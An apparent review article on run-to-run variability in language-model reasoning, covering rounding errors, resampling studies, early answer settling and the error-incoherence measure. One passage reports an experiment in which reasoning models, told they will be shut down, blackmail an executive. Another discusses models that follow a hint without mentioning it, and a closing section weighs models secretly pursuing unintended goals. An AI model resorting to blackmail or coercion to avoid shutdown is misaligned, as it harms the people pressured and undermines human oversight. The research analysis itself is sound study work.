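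The data fit this pattern. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times per question at temperature zero. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o never gave ten word-for-word identical responses to a question, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95 percent of questions. On college mathematics, it again never gave ten identical responses, and it chose the same option every time on only 50 percent of questions. In Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote different code for 74 percent of programming tasks, but the pass-or-fail result changed on only 2.4 percent. These models are older or smaller and their outputs are fairly short, so the results are better evidence for the pattern than for the rates to expect from a current reasoning model.

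### Rounding errors in reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues tested long chains of thought directly. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on 12 system setups. The setups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and the more precise FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's.

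| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The reasoning model's output length on AIME had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16, compared with about 210 for the ordinary model. Length probably explains much, but not necessarily all, of the difference in accuracy on AIME. An ordinary model that fails nearly every AIME problem has little room to vary, and on MATH500 the two models' BF16 figures are close.

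On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's responses diverged somewhere among the 12 setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Under the relation given earlier between score variance and changed outcomes, a standard deviation of 1.04 points on 500 problems corresponds to correctness changing on about 11 percent of problems between two setups. This estimate is rough because it treats problems as independent, but it again suggests that many more responses diverge than change in correctness.

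Sun and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same AIME competition, but with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. Their first 50 runs scored between 43.3 and 70.0 percent, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Yuan and colleagues used no sampling, and rounding still produced standard deviations of 5.74 points in FP16 and 9.15 in BF16. The BF16 figure may be high by chance, since 30 independent coin flips would have a standard deviation of only 9.13 points. Even so, rounding errors and a few changes of hardware moved the score about as much as random sampling did.

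Rounding probably adds little variability once sampling is on, because a run that has already diverged through sampling gains no further spread from a second trigger. Yuan and colleagues tested the two together by sampling at temperature 0.7 and averaging 16 runs on each of six setups. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. The researchers interpreted the overall pattern in their results as extra variance from low precision. But a single-run standard deviation of 6 points would by itself give 16-run averages a standard deviation of 1.5, and with 64 runs the order reversed, at 0.37 for BF16 and 0.74 for FP32.

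### ReasonBENCH's temperature test

*ReasonBENCH* tested whether sampling causes the spread in its scores by running GPT-4.1 Nano, through OpenAI's service, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The test covered three strategies (ReAct, Fleet of Agents and a tree search) on Game of 24, SciBench and sonnet writing. If sampling were the main cause, the spread should have collapsed at zero, but the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) was about as wide at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task were uninformative, because Fleet of Agents always scored 1 on the sonnets and ReAct always scored 0.

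The introduction to *ReasonBENCH* concludes that token-level sampling is not the main cause of run-to-run variability. A later section claims only that sampling is not a sufficient explanation, and lists other possible causes, including batching by the provider and random choices within the reasoning strategies.

An equal spread at temperatures 0 and 0.7 does not show how much sampling contributed at 0.7, because setting the temperature to zero removes only one trigger of divergence. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that Google describes its models' outputs at temperature zero as only mostly deterministic. In strategies that make many calls to the model, one changed token can also alter the prompts for all later calls. Sampling could therefore have caused nearly all the divergences at 0.7, while rounding and the strategies' own random choices caused those at zero.

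A better test would repeat the experiment at temperature zero on a server with batch-invariant routines. Any spread that remained would come from the strategies, such as Fleet of Agents' random selection among partial solutions, and the rest would have come from rounding. For a single plain prompt, the spread should disappear, as it did for Thinking Machines Lab and for Atil and colleagues when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

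At temperature zero, rounding can only reverse near-ties, while sampling at 0.7 can also pick clearly less probable tokens. The spread was equal at both settings, so if rounding was the main trigger at zero, near-ties were enough to produce the full spread. However, GPT-4.1 Nano's responses were mostly limited to a few hundred tokens per call, so Yuan and colleagues' results are better evidence about long chains of thought.

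### What a random trigger selects

The difference between answers A and B can be meaningful even if a rounding error decided between them. Rounding could swap "know" and "have" because the model gave them almost equal probabilities, but it could not have produced "accordion", which was far less probable. The model's probabilities determine which paths are available and how often runs take them, while the rounding error determines which of those paths a particular run takes.

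A run that counts both end days of the conference is using a real method, even if a rounding error in the fifth decimal place led it to that method. Similarly, a hiring committee might toss a coin to choose between two finalists. The toss explains which of them got the job, but the committee's judgement explains why those two were the finalists, and they would still do the job differently.

The same reasoning applies to slips. If a model drops a minus sign in 3 runs out of 100, its probabilities allowed that error too, and the 3 percent error rate is a property of the model. So tracing a difference between runs to the model's probabilities does not show that the difference reflects a method or an opinion. That depends on how the traces continue after they diverge, and on whether the divergence is a branch point, meaning it sharply changes the probabilities of the final answers, or only a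 change of wording.

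## Where in the chain the answer is decided

Researchers look for branch points by resampling. They cut a finished trace after its first k tokens, let the model continue it many times with its usual settings, and count the final answers. The share of continuations that end in answer a is an estimate of p_k(a), the probability of a given the question and the first k tokens. At k = 0 the model has written nothing, so p_0 is the answer distribution. On the 70/30 question, every run starts with A at 0.7, including the runs that end in B. Resampling a B run shows where A stopped being the more likely answer.

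Resampling takes a lot of compute. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. A 600-token trace, the longest they allowed, needs about 620 continuations, or roughly 180,000 new tokens. The number of new tokens grows with the square of the trace length, so a 10,000-token trace with the same spacing would need about 50 million. Studies of long chains therefore use fewer cuts or substitutes for resampling that need less compute.

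### Answer-distribution trajectories

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term answer-distribution trajectory for the sequence p_0, p_1, ..., p_K, which runs from the empty trace to the complete one. Several of their measures describe its shape.

The effective number of live answers is exp(H), where H = −Σ p_k(a) ln p_k(a). It is 1 when one answer is certain and 2 when two are equally likely. A 70/30 split gives 1.84, and one answer at 70 percent with thirty others at 1 percent each gives about 5.

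A switch is a change in the most probable answer from one cut of a trace to the next. Some switches occur by chance because the probabilities are estimated from 16 continuations. If answer A's true probability stayed at 0.6 and B had the rest, the estimated leader would still differ between successive cuts about 45 percent of the time, counting a tie as a change.

The point of commitment is the earliest cut after which one answer's probability stays at or above 0.8 until the end, measured as a fraction of the trace's length. If an answer's probability holds at 0.9, dips to 0.7 near the end and then recovers, the point of commitment comes after the dip.

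The same study sorts traces into eight types by whether the run's answer was right and where in the trace the correct answer was in the lead.

| Run's answer | Type | Where the correct answer led |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stable success | Throughout |
| Right | Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end |
| Right | Detour success | At the start and end, with a gap between |
| Right | Fragile success | Not at the end |
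| Wrong | Never discovered | Nowhere |
| Wrong | Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Wrong | Failed rescue | Only in the middle |
| Wrong | Stochastic miss | At the end |

If a complete trace leads to the correct answer with probability 0.9, about one in ten runs that write this exact trace will still answer incorrectly, which is a stochastic miss. A test that scores only final answers also gives full credit to a fragile success, a correct answer from a trace that more often leads to a wrong one.

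The study tested sixteen open-weight models on school arithmetic, competition algebra and science questions. Models with similar accuracy differed markedly in their mix of the eight types. The most accurate combinations of model and task, which averaged 79 percent, had fewer live answers, switched less and committed earlier than other models on the same task. Instruction-tuned models differed from their six base versions in a similar way. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the number of live answers and delayed commitment, but had less effect on switching.

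On every measure, traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages did across models or tasks. For example, the point of commitment had a standard deviation of 0.32 within a model and task and 0.16 between models. But the study sampled only one trace per question, so the 0.32 combines differences between questions with differences between runs. The study also provides little evidence about long chains of thought, because only one of the sixteen models was a reasoning model, and the 600-token limit probably cut many of that model's traces short.

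### The averaging identity

Resampled probabilities obey a rule that follows directly from their definition. Let c be the first k tokens of a trace, and let P(t | c) be the probability that the model writes token t next. Every continuation has to begin with some token, so

p_k(A) = Σ_t P(t | c) × p_(k+1)(A | c followed by t).

The right-hand side is the average of p_(k+1) over the model's own next tokens, so that average equals p_k. An answer's probability can rise or fall at any step, but the model's own continuations cannot move it in a predictable direction, because p_k would already include any predictable change. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The rule also holds for longer steps, such as a sentence.

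The identity also shows where the variance between runs comes from. Suppose there are two possible answers, count A as 1 and B as 0, and write p_k for the probability of A. The variance of the final answer, given the trace so far, is p_k(1 − p_k). Because p_(k+1) averages to p_k,

p_k(1 − p_k) = E[(p_(k+1) − p_k)²] + E[p_(k+1)(1 − p_(k+1))],

where E is the average over the model's continuations. The first term is the variance that this step settles, and the second is what remains open. Applying the same split to each later step gives

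p_0(1 − p_0) = Σ_k E[(p_(k+1) − p_k)²] + E[p_K(1 − p_K)].

The last term is the variability that remains after the trace is complete, and it arises when the model writes its answer. In the three-trace example at the beginning, it was 0.04 of the total 0.21.

In the 70/30 question, one sentence of the trace might move the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.9 with probability 0.75, and to 0.1 with probability 0.25. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, as the identity requires. The sentence contributes 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12 to the variance between runs. The variance remaining after it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in either case, so the total is 0.21. The sentence is therefore a branch point that accounts for 57 percent of the variance, and the rest of the trace accounts for the other 43 percent.

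Applying the formula to measured trajectories requires correcting for sampling error. If A's probability stayed at 0.7 throughout, two independent estimates from 16 continuations each would still have an average squared difference of 0.026. Over eight such steps, these differences add up to 0.21, the whole variance, even though the probability never changed.

Large reversals from a nearly settled state do happen, but the identity also implies that they are rare. Suppose B's probability is 0.05 at some point in a run, so that 5 percent of continuations from there end in B. At least half of the continuations in which B's probability later reaches 0.5 will end in B, so at most 10 percent of all continuations can reach 0.5.

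### Insights, tangents and stability

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, applied resampling to competition mathematics. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when continuing from it, and estimate it from 128 continuations. They prove that among traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. This is compatible with the averaging identity, because selecting traces by their outcome biases the average. In the worked example, the probability of A after the branch point averages 0.87 over runs that end in A and 0.30 over runs that end in B, but still 0.7 over all runs.

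The theorem does not cover single traces, many of which were erratic. The table shows how often the potential of correct traces on AIME 2024 dropped sharply (a "tangent"), rose sharply (an "insight"), rose without setbacks (monotonic), or stayed near zero until a very late rise.

| Model | Tangents | Insights | Monotonic | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
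| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 45% | 20% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models go off on more tangents. That is true of the Qwen models in the table, but the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had tangents in 33 and 40 percent of traces, while the larger reasoning model had them in only 18 percent. The frequency of insights is partly to be expected, because a trace that starts with a low chance of success and ends correctly must gain probability along the way. The more informative result is that the probability often rises a lot within a few tokens.

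These jumps often come where a human reader would not expect them. One AIME problem gives the time a walk takes at two speeds, including a coffee break of unknown length, and asks how long it takes at a third. Qwen2.5-1.5B's potential rose only slightly while it set up the equations and solved them for the speed. Most of the gain came when it substituted the speed back to find the length of the break, which most people would consider the easy part. Late jumps mostly came from guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising its potential at all, then gave the correct answer of 80 along with a statement that its working did not support it.

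Traces also differ in how often the model reaches the same answer when it rewrites the later part. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each trace at a fixed fraction of its length and regenerates the remainder. The original answer reappeared more often when it was correct, so reappearance is a sign of reliability that doesn't require an answer key. Part of this gap would appear even if the model regenerated the whole trace. If A is correct on the 70/30 question, a fresh run reproduces an A with probability 0.7 and a B with probability 0.3. After the branch point in the worked example, these probabilities are 0.87 and 0.70. When the model's most common answer is wrong, reappearance would probably favor the wrong answer.

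Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, tested seven reasoning models on AIME problems, continuing each trace from every point where the text changed direction with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Answers fluctuated more along traces that ended in a wrong answer. The most frequent answer among the continuations was more accurate than the original trace's answer, by up to 13 points on the 2024 problems and 10 on the 2025 problems. The study generated only one continuation per cut, often greedily, so it does not estimate p_k. The identity implies that continuing from inside a sampled trace is on average no more likely to succeed than starting again, so something else must explain the gain. Voting probably explains part of it. The limit of 8,192 new tokens per call may explain another part, since each continuation received a fresh allowance on top of the text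 it inherited.

### Which sentences carry the decision

Resampling can also show which sentences in a trace matter. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace cannot show this, because a sentence that looks decisive may be unnecessary if the model usually reaches the same answer without it.

To test a sentence, Macar and colleagues cut the trace just before it and had the model write 100 continuations. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, judged by embedding similarity, and compared their outcomes with those of runs that kept the original sentence. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outcome distributions, which measures how much they differ.

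When a sentence is removed, models often restate its idea a few sentences later, so a single removal understates what the idea contributes. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it came back. A sentence's resilience is the number of removals needed before its idea stops returning. They then measured the effect on the outcome using only runs in which the idea never reappeared.

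They applied this to a scenario in which an AI system learns that a company will shut it down and that the responsible executive is having an affair. They used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about the model's own survival, the most obvious motive, disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them changed the outcome distribution by only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome near 50/50, that is a shift of at most three or four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. The test cannot rule out a motive that the model never writes down.

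In the résumé experiment, runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99 percent of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule causal effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. To find sentences that did have an effect, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences.

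In another experiment, the answer was usually not decided at a single point in the chain. A 14-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. For each of 40 questions, the researchers took a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest 100 times. The share of runs that chose the hinted option usually rose gradually as they pasted in more sentences.

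### Answers that settle early

Resampling every sentence takes too much compute for large surveys, so other researchers interrupt the model and ask for its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence by closing the thinking stage, supplying the beginning of an answer and recording how the model completed it. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with numeric answers, search queries and the choice of a software tool.

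Averaged over the four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the trace on only 32 percent of questions, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied widely by task, with the forced answer staying the same throughout on 98 percent of tool choices and 59 percent of multiple-choice questions, but only 19 percent of numeric problems.

Datta and colleagues define a transient flip as a change of answer that reverts within three sentences. Traces averaged about three transient flips overall, with model averages ranging from 1.0 to 2.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 3.4 to 5.8 on numeric ones. On three harder tests, including AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, traces averaged between 6.5 and 7.1. On AIME, only 16 percent of the tokens came after the last change of answer.

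The rest of the chain can still be useful after an early answer. With no reasoning at all, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice problems and 60 on numeric ones. Datta and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to detect when it could stop reasoning. On numeric problems, stopping about 500 tokens early lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but stopping about 1,050 tokens early, which cut roughly half the chain, lowered it by 19.

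The finding is also weaker evidence about run-to-run variability than it seems. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option as the answer before any reasoning, so every run of a question starts from the same answer. If two runs end differently, at least one must have changed its answer. When runs split 70/30 between two answers, at least 30 percent of traces must therefore contain a change. Traces whose answer never changes come mostly from questions on which runs agree anyway.

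Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They forced the models to answer early, trained probes (small classifiers that predict the run's final answer from the model's internal states), and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and name the answer if the text already contained a definite one. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before Gemini could name an answer. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

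Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improve along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. They call reasoning with a large difference performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B (0.435 and 0.227), so question difficulty is not the only factor.

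In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. These traces contained about half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045), so these tend to appear when the model is uncertain. In one trace about Python, the probe favoured the answer that was correct for Python 2 until the text mentioned that the question specified Python 3, and text and probe then changed together. But across models and tests, Boppana and colleagues found that neither the text nor the probe consistently changed first.

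### Forcing, probing and resampling

Forcing an answer estimates what the model would output if it had to stop reasoning now, while resampling estimates what it will output if it continues. Suppose a model multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly in 95 percent of runs by writing out the steps. Before it has written anything, resampling gives the correct product a probability of about 0.95, but forcing gives it nearly 0 because the model cannot do the multiplication without those steps. Forcing gives nearly 1 once the working is complete.

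The forced probability therefore rises in almost every run, and its average at the next step is higher than its present value. By the averaging identity, this cannot happen with p_k. Changes in the forced probability therefore cannot be used to divide the between-run variance among the steps. In the example, that variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, while a single jump from 0 to 1 would add 1 to the sum of squared changes.

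Probes fall between the two. The model's internal states at a given point and the sampling settings determine the probabilities of everything it may write next, so a perfect probe of the final answer would output p_k and obey the identity. A real probe is a tiny classifier that cannot carry out the remaining steps, so at the start of the multiplication it could not predict the product either. The gradual improvement on GPQA Diamond shows that the model needs its chain of thought to find the answer, but not that another run from the same start might have reached a different answer.

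Conversely, a forced answer can be correct while the outcome is still uncertain. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) selected 24 partial traces at which the forced answer was correct. Twelve came from chains it classed as cases of harmful overthinking, and the other twelve were controls, matched for difficulty, from chains that ended correctly. It continued each trace eight times. The controls succeeded in 94 of 96 continuations and the overthinking cases in 48 of 96. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the 50-point loss among the overthinking cases runs from 28 to 72 points.

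Transient flips probably reflect the same difference. On the 70/30 question, the squared changes in p_k add up to at most 0.21 on average. A swing of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25, so a run has fewer than one such swing on average. Three transient flips per trace would mean six changes, because the answer changes and then changes back each time. Resampling could show that many changes only if the two leading answers stayed almost equally likely, so that tiny movements in p_k reversed their order. More likely, many flips show how the model completes an interrupted sentence, and the model would have reached the same answer anyway.

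The identity also depends on the model writing its own continuation. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail, or sentences taken from other traces, the blackmail rate barely changed. When they resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the rate fell by up to 100 percent for some kinds of sentence. Inserted text can put the model in a state it would never have reached by itself, so its behavior afterward is little evidence of where its ordinary runs diverge.

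### Settling points under the three readings

If the B answers on the 70/30 question are noise, the variance in the answer arises throughout the trace. With 100 steps and a slip rate of 0.36 percent per step, the probability that the final answer is A starts at 0.7 and rises slowly while no slip occurs, reaching 0.84 halfway. A slip that the model doesn't catch drops it almost to zero. The first half of the chain accounts for 0.096 of the total variance of 0.21, and the second half accounts for the rest. Traces that end in B should then show one abrupt fall each, at scattered places, while traces that end in A should show only a slow climb. If the model finds one particular calculation hard, it will slip mostly there, and the falls will cluster at that point.

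If answers vary because the model uses two different methods, most of the variance is resolved when it chooses between them. On the conference question, the probability of ending in answer A jumps to nearly 1 when the model subtracts the dates and drops to nearly 0 when it decides to count both end days. The model often chooses in its opening sentences, but it may choose late if it abandons its first approach. Resampling can locate the choice, but telling whether the continuations use different methods requires reading them.

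Under the no-settled-belief reading, the answer could settle early or late. It may drift as considerations accumulate, as in the experiment with the professor's hint, so that no single sentence is responsible. Or the model may favor one answer in its first few sentences, more or less by chance, and spend the rest of the trace supporting it. Probes and forced answers would then show high confidence from early on in every run, but the answer would be A in seventy runs and B in thirty. Early settling is therefore poor evidence of a prior opinion, unless the probability of A was already near 0 or 1 before the trace began.

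## Whether longer reasoning makes answers less stable

Longer reasoning could make answers either less or more stable, because it gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to catch them. Researchers have studied the effect in three ways. Some compare questions that draw long traces with questions that draw short ones, but those questions also differ in difficulty. Some compare long and short runs of the same question, which holds difficulty fixed but doesn't explain why some runs were longer. Others change the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. Only in this third approach do researchers assign the amount of reasoning, as they would assign doses in a drug trial.

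Answers are less stable on questions that draw long reasoning, and in the longer runs of a given question, but a larger reasoning budget seems to make them slightly more stable.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made all three comparisons using a measure they call error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. The measure uses the standard statistical split of a predictor's expected error into the square of its bias (how far its average prediction is from the truth) and its variance (how much its predictions scatter around that average). Statisticians usually apply this to a model retrained many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed, sampled it repeatedly, and divided the variance by the total error.

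The calculation is simplest when each run names one answer. Write the answer as a list with a 1 for the option chosen and a 0 for every other option. The Brier score of a run is the squared distance between this list and the list for the correct answer, which is 0 for a correct run and 2 for a wrong one. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, and c is the correct answer, then

error = 2(1 − p(c))

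squared bias = (1 − p(c))² + Σ p(a)², summed over the wrong answers

variance = 1 − Σ p(a)², summed over all answers.

The variance is the probability that two runs disagree, or one minus run-to-run agreement.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and gives the same wrong answer in all other runs. The error is 2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the variance is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, so error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6.

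With two competing answers, error-incoherence always equals the model's accuracy p, because the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p). If the model improves from 60 to 90 percent, run-to-run agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.82, and error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The answers are steadier, but a larger share of the remaining error comes from departures from the usual answer. Error-incoherence is higher still when the wrong answers differ from one another, though never above (1 + p)/2. At 60 percent accuracy, for example, splitting the wrong runs evenly among four answers raises it from 0.6 to 0.75.

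For a single question, then, error-incoherence mostly restates accuracy. It is more informative over a set of questions, where the study divides the summed variance by the summed error. A model that is always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth has an accuracy of 90 percent and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of the ten, and gives the same wrong answer to a question whenever it gets it wrong, has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0.9.

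The study's main figures for multiple-choice questions use a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can give very different values. When each run names one answer, the result is close to the share of runs that miss the modal answer divided by the share that miss the correct one. The 60/40 question therefore scores almost 1, as does any question whose modal answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues reduced this effect for the commercial models by asking for a probability for each option instead of a single letter. They report the same qualitative pattern with the Brier version, which is easier to interpret.

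### Questions that draw long reasoning

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included GPQA, 5,700 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. On SWE-bench, the study recorded which unit tests each run's code passed and applied the same split to those results.

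Each question had at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each run three times. The variance includes the effect of changing the examples, so it is probably higher than it would be if the prompt stayed the same.

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by average reasoning length and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length on both GPQA and SWE-bench. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same values and slopes, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

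Questions that draw long reasoning are also harder, and accuracy fell across the groups. Critics' first complaint about the study was that harder questions produce more mistakes, while nothing suggests that they also produce more consistent misbehaviour, so the share of error due to variance was bound to rise. They are right that this comparison can't separate length from difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting by length selects for difficulty.

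Hard questions could instead have produced steady wrong answers, for instance where a common misconception leads every run to the same option, so the result is not true by definition. Lower accuracy on its own tends to lower error-incoherence, so a rise means that the errors come from different sorts of question. Compared with easy material, a larger share of the error on hard material comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, and a smaller share from questions it misses almost every time.

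### Long and short runs of one question

To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each GPQA question at their median length and compared error-incoherence between the halves. They did the same on SWE-bench, measuring length by the number of actions. On both benchmarks, the longer halves had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy.

Because the two halves have about the same total error, a larger share of error from variance means more variance in absolute terms. Two long runs on the same question are therefore less likely to agree than two short ones. Average accuracy can still stay the same, just as two models with equal scores can differ in how many of their answers change between runs.

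Critics offered an explanation that would apply to any reasoner. For many questions, only one or two answers may have a short plausible justification, while several have a long one, so longer arguments would end in more varied answers. This objection applies to the median split because it holds even when the question is the same. It weakens the claim that length disrupts a model's reasoning, but long runs would still disagree more, and someone who sees an unusually long trace would still have reason to ask again.

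A more basic difficulty is that the length of a run is an outcome, not something researchers assigned. Suppose a model stops after 2,000 tokens when its calculation gives a whole number and tries again, for up to 10,000 tokens, when it gets an awkward fraction. The long runs are then the ones that ran into trouble. Their answers would probably vary more than those of the short runs even if the model had to stop at 2,000 tokens, and they might vary more than they do with the retries, since the retries fix some of the errors. The median split is compatible with length causing instability, with trouble causing both, and with long reasoning correcting some of the errors that trouble causes.

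### Larger reasoning budgets

Changing the reasoning budget avoids this difficulty. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models and budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy. They slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

In the models where both total error and variance's share of it fell with longer reasoning, variance must have fallen proportionally more than error, so their answers became more stable. Sonnet 4's error also fell, but variance became a larger share of it, so the ratio alone does not show whether its variance rose or fell.

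Hägele and colleagues correctly emphasise that the difference between long and short runs is much larger than the effect of the budget, but the two figures measure different things. Patients who stay longer in hospital die more often than those who go home early, yet keeping a given patient an extra day may help. Similarly, an unusually long trace can be a bad sign even if a larger budget helps the model.

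Budgets are also an imperfect treatment, since the companies don't publish how the settings work. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 traces, relative to length. They found no clear relation on GPQA, while on MMLU more frequent "Wait"s were associated with higher error-incoherence. The models also date from 2025, so it's uncertain whether the small benefit of larger budgets holds for the much stronger models of late 2026.

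### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether larger models make more consistent errors. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them and compared the sizes of Qwen3 within each group. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. On MMLU, Gemma 3's error-incoherence also rose with size in its hardest group, but Llama 3's did not. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

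The value falls on easy questions even though higher accuracy would normally raise it. This implies that the errors larger models still make on easy questions are concentrated on those they miss consistently. Some of these errors may be faults in the test. The study assumes that every answer key is correct, so if a model always gave the right answer to a question with a wrong key, its error would count entirely as bias.

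Two other results in the study have little to do with reruns. In the first, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. But the networks used greedy decoding, and the variance was measured across 4,096 starting points, so it describes differences between problems. In the second, 11 people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models by either intelligence or coherence. The more intelligent entities ranked as less coherent, but coherence there meant pursuing a consistent set of goals, not giving the same answer twice.

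Critics complained that the paper's summary stressed the cases in which error-incoherence rose with model size, although it stayed the same or fell in most experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence was far more robust. In their blog summary, the researchers fairly describe the relation with model intelligence as inconsistent.

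### What the measure says about danger

Hägele and colleagues' larger claim, about safety, is that if variance dominates the errors of advanced AI systems on long tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Most of the dispute has been about this inference.

One objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the amount of harm. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while a broken model that always prints the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. Critics added that bias in these tests usually reflects a lack of ability rather than an unwanted goal. For example, a weak model that always picks the same wrong option on a chemistry question has a misconception.

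Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but defended the measure for capable ones. He argued that developers already work hard to reduce total error, so the open question is what the remaining errors look like. A model that secretly worked towards its own ends would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. A model with an error-incoherence of 0.999 would be better, because an unintended goal would not persist from one run to the next unless training had rewarded it.

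That reply is persuasive about coordination between runs but not about what happens within one. If a model adopts a harmful plan in one run out of 100 and carries it out competently, its error-incoherence is 0.99, yet that run could do serious damage on its own. Members of the team have since acknowledged that consistency within a run is a separate property, which they did not measure, and they revised their blog summary to describe more precisely what the measure covers. This objection concerns how the results are used and applies equally to all three comparisons. It gives no reason to doubt that long runs of a question disagree more.

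### Overthinking

Researchers call continued reasoning "overthinking" when it adds nothing or makes answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) extended the reasoning of mid-sized models by prompting them to "Wait & think". Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The study attributes much of the early gain to greater variation in the answers rather than better reasoning.

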